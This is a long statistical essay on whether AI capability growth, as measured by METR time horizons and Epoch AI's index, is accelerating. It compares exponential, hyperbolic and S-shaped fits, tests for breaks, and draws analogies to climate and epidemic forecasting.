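Some errors shared by all systems don't affect whether the log curve bends. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all systems together. An equal percentage error moves the log curve up without changing its slope or bending it, so they trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon. Errors that affect only the strongest systems are more of a problem, because those systems are all at the end of the record,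 where a small shift does the most to create a bend.

### The test on METR's record

σ can be estimated from real residuals instead of guessed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists release dates alongside METR's estimates on its original set of tasks. Sixteen systems set a new record when they came out, from GPT-2 in November 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, if GPT-3.5 is dated to its original release in March 2022. A quadratic fitted to these sixteen leaves residuals with σ = 0.28, much smaller than the 0.5 assumed in the example. The fitted growth rate rises from 1.05 per year to 1.67 per year, so the doubling time falls from about eight months to five.

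The rise of 0.63 is 2.2 standard errors, just above the significance threshold of 2.16 for sixteen points, so a decision about a single system could change the result.

| Systems in the fit | Rise in growth rate over six years | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 0.63 | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 left out | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 left out | 0.48 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o added | 0.78 | 0.32 | 2.5 |

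METR tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which set no record. GPT-4o counts as a record only if it is dated to its first release, in May. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is imprecise, at 289 minutes with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The errors are also probably not independent, because all five record-setters from June 2024 to February 2025 lie below the fitted curve. With this much noise, the test would have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the growth rate over six years, but it could easily miss a much smaller increase.

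A close fit to a straight line doesn't show that the growth rate is constant. METR reported an R² of 0.98 for the line and, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), took this as strong evidence of exponential growth. R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for. When a series rises ten-thousandfold, nearly any rising curve accounts for most of the variation. On the sixteen points, the quadratic, in which the growth rate rises by 60 per cent, has an R² of 0.990, only slightly above the straight line's 0.987.

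### METR's doubling times by window

METR usually reports a possible speed-up by giving doubling times for different periods. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 166 to 240 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added later systems and compared the original tasks with the enlarged set.

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set | Growth rate, enlarged set |
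|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 1.3 a year |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 1.9 a year |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.9 a year |

The doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 show that recent growth is faster than early growth, but not that growth is still speeding up. The periods they cover overlap, and all three include the data since 2024. If growth had changed pace only once, early in 2024, and been steady before and after, the whole record would still give the longest doubling time and the latest period the shortest. A curve that bends continuously would give the same order.

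The size of the difference depends on the tasks. On the original set, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 overlaps widely with the interval for the whole record. On the enlarged set, the doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter than on the original set, although the systems are mostly the same. The only evidence for the pace before 2023 comes from three systems, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not retest them on the enlarged set, so its whole-record figure combines their old estimates with new ones for later systems.

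Kwa and colleagues already suspected a speed-up in early 2025, because OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). That result would be striking if o3 had been chosen in advance, but the chance that at least one of the twelve leading systems would stand out this far is about 7 per cent. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025, which rested on seven systems.

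Later data have not shortened the doubling time much further. Poleg's chart, which uses METR's results file and runs to April 2026, gives about 188 days for the whole record and 129 since 2023. If growth had kept accelerating strongly, the second figure should have dropped noticeably from the earlier 131 days as new systems were added. But the newer data add only five months, and METR's March 2026 correction lowered the latest horizons. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, also describes two growth rates, roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, and predicts a return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027.

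### One change of slope or a continuing bend

A log curve can fail a test for straightness because the growth rate kept rising or because it rose only once. Only a continuing rise would suggest that the growth rate increases with the level, but the two patterns can look almost identical over the period the data covers.

Suppose growth climbs steadily from 0.7 to 1.7 a year over six years. Two joined straight lines, with growth of 0.95 a year in the first half and 1.45 in the second, typically differ from the resulting log curve by only 0.06, or 6 per cent. With σ = 0.28, it would take about a hundred independent points to separate the two at two standard errors, and METR's record has sixteen. Yet three years after the end of the data, the two forecasts differ by a factor of five.

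An ordinary test for a change in slope is enough if the analyst knows in advance when the change might have happened. Usually the analyst tries many dates and keeps the best, which makes an impressive result more likely to arise by chance. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, showed how to estimate several breaks at unknown dates and provided thresholds that allow for the search. For a single coefficient that may change anywhere in the middle 70 per cent of a long record, the threshold rises from about 2 standard errors to 2.9. If the fitted lines have to meet at the break, the correction is smaller, because neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit. A standard approximation puts the threshold in that case at about 2.6 when the search covers the middle 80 per cent. Short or correlated records need a higher threshold, which the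 analyst can find by simulating steady growth many times and repeating the whole search on each simulated record.

### Epoch AI's breakpoint of April 2024

Epoch AI searched for a break in the ECI using 149 systems released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 held the top score when they came out. It tried 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the record and fitted two lines joined at each one. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

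Epoch AI compared the broken line with a straight one using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and gives better fits lower scores. The broken line scored 43.6 and the straight line 48.8, which implies that adding the break cut the sum of squared residuals by about 42 per cent. If the break date had been fixed in advance, an improvement this large would occur by chance in about 0.7 per cent of records whose underlying trend is straight. Allowing for the search for the best date raises that to roughly 4 per cent, if the errors are independent and the points evenly spread. This is moderate evidence of a bend, and correlated errors would weaken it.

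The date is much less certain than "8 April" suggests. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40 per cent. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, reports a piecewise fit that puts the break in February or March of that year. It argues that OpenAI's o1-preview, the first system built to reason step by step before answering, could not have started the faster trend because it came out only in September.

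The fitted model may explain part of this puzzle, because it uses joined lines, which cannot show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, the best-fitting pair of joined lines would bend upward before the jump to meet the higher scores after it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a leap by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning systems. This model did best overall on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning systems showed a one-off gain and then a trend two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure. On the fourth, built from WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but the test had little power because only about a year of data came from before reasoning systems. Epoch AI also checked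 that more frequent releases, which can make progress look faster, did not produce the result.

In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI describes the advance since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for non-reasoning systems. The two fitted lines are 4.7 points apart at the changeover, which equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

The quadratic test can also address the separate question of whether growth has been steady since then. Thirteen reasoning systems set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026. A quadratic fitted to their scores implies that the pace rose by 4.5 points a year over these 21 months, with a standard error of 4.3, so a straight line describes the data so far adequately. But the 95 per cent interval runs from a slowdown of 5 points a year to a speed-up of 14, so the scores are compatible with a pace that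 stayed constant and with one that more than doubled. The linear fit is therefore only weak evidence against a continuing bend.

### How soon a new break would show

Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores for a world in which the pace of progress suddenly doubles. A search for a single break identified the change about three months after it happened. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection came 27 per cent sooner when all simulated systems accelerated than when only a quarter did.

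Theory predicts almost exactly this effect of noise. At a fixed sampling rate, the error in a newly changed slope falls as t^(−3/2), where t is the time since the break. The waiting time should therefore grow as σ^(2/3), where σ is the noise level, so eight times the noise should make the wait four times as long. By the same reasoning, a larger acceleration should show up considerably sooner, but Ho and colleagues were surprised to find that its size made little difference.

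Three months is a best case because the simulated acceleration begins on a single day and has exactly the form the search looks for. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods. A gradual bend changes the slope very little at first, so it takes longer to separate from noise.

### Trends that wander

So far, each error has affected only one point, which suits measurement mistakes. A breakthrough also raises later points, because later systems build on it. If every period adds a steady gain plus a random shock that never fades, ln A is a random walk with drift and, in econometric terms, has a unit root.

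A random walk can drift above its expected path for years, then below it, and trace a smooth arc with no change in the underlying growth rate. The arc registers as a bend in the quadratic test. More data of the same kind make these false positives more frequent, because the calculated standard error shrinks much faster than the true uncertainty.

The remedy is to test the growth between successive points instead of the levels. If the shocks are independent, an upward trend in those growth rates is again evidence of a bend. This test is less precise because the standard error of c falls as L^(−3/2) instead of L^(−5/2), so doubling the length of the record divides it by 2.8 instead of 5.7. If shocks in a single year have a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated change in growth rate over six years of data has a standard error of about 0.4 per year, however often the analyst samples.

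Records of AI progress probably contain both kinds of error. A lucky score on METR's tasks doesn't affect the next system's score, while a new training method raises all later scores. The Dickey–Fuller test, the usual check for a unit root, has little power with fifteen or twenty points, so an analyst of a short record should report the result both with and without assuming a unit root.

### Tests for explosive growth

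Economists who study price bubbles look for something stronger than a random walk. They relate each change in a series y to its previous level:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + δ·y(t−1) + error

The series has a unit root if δ is zero, tends to return to a typical level if δ is negative, and is explosive if δ is positive, with each increase leading to a larger one. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) estimate this equation over many periods with different start and end dates, take the largest test statistic, and compare it with thresholds from simulation. This lets them date bubbles that form and burst within a long series. They mainly apply the method to the monthly ratio of prices to dividends in the American stock market from 1871 to 2010.

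The method can test for feedback because it measures whether growth rises with the level, but it has to be applied to ln A. A positive δ then means that the growth rate itself rises with the level. Applied to A, the method would give a positive result even for a savings account at constant interest, because the yearly gain rises with the balance.

Even then, a short record of AI progress suits the test poorly. The standard thresholds apply when steady drift is negligible next to the random shocks, as is roughly true of the ratio of share prices to dividends. The logarithm of the time horizon has drifted upward by more than 1 a year, so it would need different thresholds. Phillips, Shi and Yu also recommend that the shortest stretch tested cover a share 0.01 + 1.8/√n of the record, where n is the number of observations. That share is about 5 per cent for 1,680 months of data, but nearly half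 for fourteen points. A minimum of seven points leaves hardly any room to search for the start of an explosive phase. The equation also requires evenly spaced observations, and AI companies don't release systems on a regular schedule.

### The third derivative in *Jolting Technologies*

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes a method designed specifically to detect accelerating AI progress. He defines a "jolt" as a positive third derivative of capability, meaning that acceleration increases, and calls this superexponential growth. The method smooths a series, estimates its derivatives and combines several signs of a jolt, such as its shape and duration.

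The definition of a jolt as a positive third derivative does not distinguish a log curve that bends from one that is straight. The third derivative of e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive for any positive k, so ordinary exponential growth counts as a jolt. A = t³ also counts, because its third derivative is 6, even though its percentage growth falls throughout. Orban notes that a positive third derivative isn't enough to make doubling times shrink, but he keeps it as the criterion.

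His dimensionless jolt could address this problem. It is the third derivative times the level, divided by the product of the first and second derivatives. It equals 1 for every exponential, 1/3 for t³, and more than 1 for hyperbolic growth. Comparing it with 1 instead of 0 would test for something close to a rising growth rate, but the test would still be noisy. When errors are independent, the third difference of four successive measurements has 4.5 times the error of a single measurement. The second difference, which is enough to show a bend in ln A, has 2.4 times the error.

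Orban tested the detector only on simulated series. At the low noise level it detected 95 per cent of jolts, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. At the high noise level it detected 85 per cent, with a false positive rate of 15 per cent. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common jolts are. If one series in ten contains a jolt, only about 39 per cent of alarms at the high noise level are correct. Orban says the idea still needs testing on real data, and his results do not show that AI progress has jolted.

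### The dispute over a warming surge

Climate scientists have argued over the same question with a much longer record. Global temperature has risen steadily since the 1970s, and 2023 broke records by a wide margin. To test whether warming had sped up, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, applied changepoint models to four temperature records covering 1850 to 2023. These models search for breaks at unknown dates and can allow for correlation between neighbouring years. In most of the records, the team detected no change in the warming rate after the 1970s.

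They then calculated how large an increase the test could have detected. Across the records, the rate of warming would have had to rise by at least 55 per cent. An increase of a third, which would matter a great deal for policy, could have gone undetected. The word "yet" in their title is therefore important, because the finding is as much about the statistical power of the data as about the climate.

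Foster and Rahmstorf replied in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, first circulated in 2025. They estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun had contributed to past temperatures and subtracted those contributions, instead of waiting for more years of data or lowering the threshold. In the adjusted data, warming since about 2015 is significantly faster than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

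The two results are compatible because they come from different series. The raw record contains year-to-year swings that hide a moderate change of slope, and the adjusted record has less of this noise. Halving σ cuts the time needed to detect a given change by more than a third, according to the scaling rule for a new slope. But Foster and Rahmstorf's conclusion depends on the adjustment. If the adjustment removes too little of a recent El Niño, some natural warmth stays in the last few years of the record and steepens the trend.

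Some of this can be done for AI. The item-response model of Nguyen and Fithian allows for one source of scatter, the varying difficulty of tasks of equal length. But subtracting the effect of computing power would remove part of the growth whose shape is in question, because computing power has risen along with AI capability. El Niño comes and goes, so removing its effect leaves the long-run trend almost intact.

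## Comparing exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped fits

The quadratic test can show that a trend bends, but a forecast needs a formula for the whole curve. Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped curves can fit the same data almost equally well and then diverge, with the exponential continuing its steady growth, the hyperbolic curve approaching a singularity and the S-shaped curve levelling off.

### Scoring rival curves

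Least squares picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared misses. The analyst first has to decide whether to measure a miss in units or as a proportion. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's time horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at about 110 minutes, so a 20 per cent miss is 0.4 seconds for GPT-2 and 22 minutes for o3. In a fit to raw minutes, the second miss, once squared, counts about 11 million times as much as the first, so the early systems have almost no influence on the curve. In a fit to logarithms, the two misses count the same. The choice should match how the measurement errors behave. METR's intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so its errors grow with the horizon, which favours logarithms.

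A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always comes closer to the data. The AIC, which Epoch AI used to test for a break, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both charge for the extra parameters. With normally distributed errors,

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2p

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared misses, p is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. With sixteen points, an extra parameter has to cut RSS by 12 per cent to pay for itself under AIC and by 16 per cent under BIC. The AIC hurdle is low. In a record this short, a useless parameter clears it by chance about one time in five. A version with a small-sample correction, AICc, raises the charge for adding a squared term from 2 points to 3.6.

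For METR's sixteen record-setting systems, the squared term lowers AIC by about 3.0, BIC by 2.2 and AICc by 1.3, which is weak evidence for the bend. To use any of these criteria to compare a fit to minutes with a fit to the logarithms of minutes, the analyst must first add twice the sum of the logarithms to the second fit's score.

Held-out forecasts are a more direct test, because they use data that were not used in the fit. Epoch AI compared eight curves by fitting each one to the early part of a record and predicting the later points, then adding one more observation to the fitted part and repeating the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It then left out observations in turn and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of these trials. Because several accelerating curves did well on any one measure, Epoch AI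 could not determine a precise growth rate.

The forecasts overlap heavily, so there are far fewer independent tests than forecasts. The comparison also ranks only the eight curves included, none of which levels off, so it can't show whether progress is approaching a ceiling.

### A hyperbola that resembles an exponential

Suppose a quantity grows hyperbolically, and its growth rate rises from 0.8 to 1.6 a year over six years. The growth rate along a hyperbola is g₀/(1 − t/T), so a doubling in six years puts the singularity T at year 12. The log-growth curve is then

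ln A = ln A₀ − 9.6 ln(1 − t/12)

where 9.6 is g₀ times T. Now take sixteen evenly spaced points on this curve, without noise, and fit a straight line and a quadratic to their logarithms. The line typically misses by 0.19, and by 0.40 at the last point. In METR's record the noise is 0.28, so the misses are roughly the size of the noise. The quadratic typically misses by only 0.02. The next table gives each curve's forecast as a multiple of the last recorded value.

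| Years after the record ends | Straight line | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 23 | 49 |
| 3 | 18 | 138 | 776 |
| 6 | 479 | 62,000 | infinite |

After three years, the hyperbola is 43 times as high as the straight line. With METR's level of noise, the quadratic test would detect the bend in about seven in ten such records, and in the other three the analyst would probably report steady growth. Distinguishing the hyperbola from the quadratic is much harder. Separating them by two standard errors would take almost 600 independent points within the same six years, although their forecasts differ nearly sixfold three years later.

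The exponent r also matters when someone rejects a hyperbolic fit. Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to METR's data and found that the linear and hyperbolic ones fitted poorly. With r = 2, the simplest hyperbola, the growth rate rises in proportion to the level, so it would have had to increase 3,300-fold between GPT-2's 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes. With r = 1.1, close to the value in the example, it would have had to increase only 2.2-fold. A short record can easily rule out a hyperbola with r = 2 without ruling out one with r = 1.1.

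Which curve fits best can also depend on the measure. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one commenter argues, partly based on AIC, that a horizon defined relative to human performance probably grows hyperbolically. The commenter accepts that METR's own measure, which uses a fixed success rate, probably grows exponentially.

### How a logistic curve hides its ceiling

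A logistic curve with ceiling K has the formula

A = K / (1 + e^(−k(t−t₀)))

Long before t₀ it is almost identical to the exponential Ke^(k(t−t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives exactly 1 − A/K, so on a logarithmic scale the logistic curve lies below the exponential by

−ln(1 − A/K)

This gap is 0.11 when A is a tenth of the ceiling, and reaches 0.5 only at 39 per cent of it.

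In practice the ceiling is even harder to detect, because nobody knows the early exponential in advance. The analyst fits a straight line to the whole record, and the change in slope removes most of the gap. The next table assumes sixteen evenly spaced points over six years, an initial growth rate of 1.2 a year and noise of 0.28. The last column gives the average result of an ideal test for exactly this departure from a straight line.

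| Share of the ceiling at the last point | Gap below the early exponential | Typical miss of the best straight line | Departure in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.32 | 4.6 |

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point halfway to the ceiling, where the gain per year is largest and the growth rate has already fallen by half. Even at that point, the ideal test would usually not reach significance. By the time the ceiling is obvious, most of the growth is over. Kwa and colleagues gave a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve. They argued that its early part looks like an exponential and that a plateau is "essentially impossible to predict" without signs of levelling off.

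### A sigmoid that had already turned

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani challenged METR's exponential in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's horizon estimates for fifteen leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The fit minimised the squared error in raw minutes. On this curve, AI progress began to slow after an inflection point on 6 June 2025, about eight months before their preprint.

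A sigmoid refitted to METR's published estimates with the same inflection date has the same error and a ceiling of about 207 minutes (three and a half hours). Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, which does not minimise errors in minutes. An exponential fitted to minimise those errors has a mean squared error of roughly 86. About four-fifths of the sigmoid's advantage therefore comes from fitting in minutes rather than logarithms, and the rest comes from the shape of the curve.

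The raw scale also hides how badly the sigmoid fits the early systems. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 18 seconds, while METR's estimate was 5.4 minutes. For GPT-2 it gives about a ten-thousandth of a second instead of 2 seconds. These errors are tiny when measured in minutes, so they add almost nothing to the total error.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that it is unfair to compare errors between models fitted by different methods, and that they evaluated every curve on the data used to fit it. They present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not as a forecast. They also write that METR had fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection far in the future, although the current version of the METR study reports no such fit. A later conference version changes the title from a question to a denial, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its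 abstract repeats that the inflection has passed.

### The ceiling's profile likelihood

The profile likelihood shows how tightly these fifteen estimates constrain the ceiling. Andreas Raue and colleagues proposed it as a test of identifiability in 2009. The method fixes the ceiling at each of a range of trial values and refits the other parameters. The usual 95 per cent interval contains every trial value for which twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best fit is less than 3.84. If twice the drop never reaches 3.84 on one side of the best fit, the data do not limit the ceiling in that direction.

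This calculation fits the sigmoid to the logarithms of the fifteen horizons, assuming errors that are independent and of equal size in percentage terms.

| Ceiling | Twice the drop in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | 6.4 |
| 6.7 hours | 3.4 |
| 16.7 hours | 1.3 |
| None | 0 |

The sigmoid's fit keeps improving as its ceiling rises, so the best sigmoid has an infinite ceiling, which makes it an exponential. The 95 per cent interval for the ceiling starts at about six hours and has no upper limit. Fitting the same data in minutes gave a ceiling of three and a half hours, but that ceiling is rejected when the fit uses logarithms. Correlated errors would weaken the rejection but would not give the interval an upper limit.

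The ceiling is therefore practically non-identifiable. If it were structurally non-identifiable, the profile would be completely flat.

### What the next systems did to the fits

Newer systems provide a held-out test of the fitted ceiling. METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a few days after the last system in the sample. That estimate is above the ceiling, though the lower end of its interval, 109 minutes, is below it. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March.

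These last two values come from METR's enlarged set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent. Removing an increase of the same proportion from the estimate for Opus 4.6 still leaves nearly eight hours, more than twice the ceiling of three and a half hours. These horizons are imprecise because they are near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, but the error is unlikely to be large enough for that ceiling to be correct.

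The long-run exponential did no better, however. Fitted to the logarithms of the same fifteen systems' time horizons, it gives 2.8 hours for February 2026, while the sigmoid gives about 3.0. Both are too low by roughly a factor of four. An exponential that starts from GPT-5's 214 minutes and doubles every 131 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023, gives about nine hours. The new systems are therefore evidence against this particular ceiling and the slower of METR's growth rates. They do not rule out S-shaped growth, because a sigmoid with a ceiling of several hundred hours would fit the longer record about as well as an exponential.

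The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes a similar criticism. It points out that the next AI model departed from the fitted sigmoid, and compares the fit with official solar power forecasts, which predicted a levelling-off year after year while deployment kept growing. The essay accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but argues that it need not end when someone happens to analyse the data.

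For a process nobody understands, it recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives a trend an even chance of lasting as long as it already has. If AI's current trend began seven years ago, the probability that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/(7+2), or 22 per cent. The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the current trend instead began with the faster growth of 2024, it is about two years old and the probability is 50 per cent. The rule is a way to choose a starting assumption and does not take the shape of the curve into account.

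### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge, Bastani and Bastani also proposed a model with an explanation for the recent growth. They suggest that the gains from larger models and more data had begun to level off, and that training systems to reason step by step then started a second wave of improvement. Their equation is

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model and r the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for systems without it. Both b and r follow sigmoids. The fit puts the inflection of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026.

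The second date is more than six months after the last system in the sample. In the fitted model, reasoning was still less than halfway to its ceiling when the data ended, and the earlier table shows that a ceiling is almost undetectable at that stage. The size, speed and timing of the second wave all have to be estimated from the reasoning systems, which make up at most seven of the fifteen systems. The preprint gives no uncertainty interval for the wave's inflection date.

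Ge, Bastani and Bastani compared sigmoids, splines and exponentials as shapes for b and r. They fitted all three by maximising the likelihood of passes and failures on METR's tasks, and used minutes only to compare the fits. The mean squared error in minutes was 204 for sigmoids, 512 for splines and 2,875 for exponentials, which they take as support for the sigmoids. But a spline can imitate a sigmoid closely, so its larger error probably has more to do with the method than with the shape.

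A theorem in the preprint covers the product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Early on, each component grows at rate 1, so the product grows at rate k. The growth rate then falls by about 1 each time a component levels off, until it reaches zero. In that idealised case the log-growth curve bends downward throughout, whereas METR's record is straight or bends upward. For growth to stay steady or speed up, new components have to enter along the way, as reasoning does in the fitted model. A forecast then depends on whether another breakthrough of similar size arrives, which Ge, Bastani and Bastani say cannot be determined from the data.

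They report that the two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview predate this, so they cannot be used to test the plateau. But both estimates are far above the exponential and therefore also far above the two-part model, whose fitted level was too low.

### Four curves with the same past

Another reanalysis on LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoids the dispute about scale by modelling each system's passes and failures directly. Like the second model of Nguyen and Fithian, it allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. It models ability over time with one of four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a saturating S-curve. Since ability corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially.

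The four models predict held-out results about equally well. Their ELPD-LOO scores, which estimate how well a model predicts each observation when fitted to the others, differ by at most about 6 points. Their forecasts of when the 50 per cent horizon will reach one month and 125 years differ much more.

| Curve for ability | Average date for one month | Average date for 125 years | 95 per cent interval for 125 years |
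|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

These intervals are calculated as if the chosen curve were correct, so they leave out the uncertainty about which curve to use. They are also too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as exact.

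The post also fits a curve with a singularity. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a range of plausible values chosen before seeing the data, and narrow it using the data. The estimated date of the singularity barely moved from the prior because the data contained almost no information about it. A reader who saw only the final estimate could mistake the analyst's assumption for a finding.

In a comment on the post, Thomas Kwa noted that METR has data going back to GPT-2 and suggested that some of the four curves would fit that data badly. He guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit best over the full period. Adding the older systems brought the scores even closer, to within about 3 points of each other. But all the smooth curves fit the change of pace around 2024 poorly, so the earlier data revealed more about this shared weakness than about which curve fits best.

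### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in 2020, with daily data and a much better understanding of the process. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it was still expanding. They added a confined group to the standard model of susceptible, infected and recovered people. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, because they do essential work or break the rules.

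In this model, the infection curve starts to bend downward on a logarithmic scale as soon as confinement begins. Infections then peak and fall if enough people stay confined, but return to exponential growth at a slower rate if too many leave. With one set of rates based on the Spanish data, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to about a month, and infections never peak as a result of confinement. For them to do so, p would have to be below about 0.003 a day instead of 0.007. The bend takes roughly two weeks to develop, and the two outcomes look much the same early on.

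Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, which included only 18 days after schools closed. The curve matched the past data well, but the fit gave only a 26 per cent probability that confinement would produce a peak. The 95 per cent range for the forecast included both a flattening curve and renewed exponential growth. Cases actually peaked around 18 April. But Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, changing the process the model described, so the peak doesn't show that the 26 per cent estimate was wrong.

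Better records would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated complete, noise-free data from their own equations, using rates at which confinement fails to control the epidemic, and fitted the growing phase. The possible futures still varied widely, and 3 per cent of them wrongly showed the epidemic under control. Their fitting method allowed for errors of unknown size even though this data set had none, so the result shows practical rather than structural non-identifiability. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecast. Even after the real epidemic had peaked, the estimated date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

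Turning points are much easier to recognise once they have passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-shaped curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect its three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. The estimated final size of the second wave ranged from 223 to 271 cases in the first week after the last turning point, then settled near 249.

Forecasters have sometimes predicted a peak a few days ahead. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, completed on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the turning point at 13 April. The city was already locked down and the peak was near, so we can infer little from this success about forecasts made during early exponential growth. Castro and colleagues also accept that prediction works over a short horizon.

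Knowing what limits the growth can extend that horizon, because fitting curves to early data cannot supply this information. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, and found that estimates of the final size settled down only when the data extended slightly beyond the turning point. But mosquitoes carry Zika, and their numbers in Brazil fall to a low level from May each year, so a turning point before May was likely. Fixing the turning point close to its true date brought the estimated final size close to the value from the full data.

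## Why the same series fits both a trend and a feedback loop

Even a noise-free record of A at every instant would not show whether the level of A drives its growth. Any steadily rising series that a feedback law can produce could also come from a trend that depends only on the date, and vice versa.

### The proof

Let A(t) be a smooth series whose slope is always positive. In a pure time trend, dA/dt = h(t), so the gain per year depends only on the date. Outside factors such as funding or cheaper chips might drive such a trend. In a pure feedback law, dA/dt = f(A), so the gain per year depends only on the current level of A.

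We can build the trend by measuring the slope of the series at every date and calling it h(t). An equation with slope h(t) and the same starting value as the series reproduces the series exactly.

To build the feedback law, note that a series that always rises passes through each level only once. Each level A therefore has its own date, τ(A). Look up that date and read off the slope:

f(A) = h(τ(A))

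The date corresponding to level A(t) is t, so f(A(t)) = h(t). Since h(t) is the series' actual slope at time t, the feedback law also fits exactly.

The hyperbola from the first section, with r = 1.5, fits both a trend and a feedback loop. Its feedback law is dA/dt = 0.5A^1.5 and its path is A = 16/(4−t)², so the trend dA/dt = 32/(4−t)³ produces the same numbers. Both equations give a gain of 4 a year in year 2 and 32 a year in year 3, and both have a singularity in year 4, so even perfectly hyperbolic growth doesn't prove feedback.

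A mixture of a quarter of h(t) and three-quarters of f(A) also gives the same series, as does any other mixture whose weights add up to one. Data on A alone are therefore compatible with feedback causing all of the growth, none of it, or anything in between.

The equations differ in what happens after a disturbance. Suppose an outside intervention doubles A from 4 to 8 in year 2. Under the trend, A still grows by 4 a year at that moment, and the singularity stays in year 4. Under the feedback law, growth jumps to 11.3 a year, and the singularity moves earlier, to about year 3.4.

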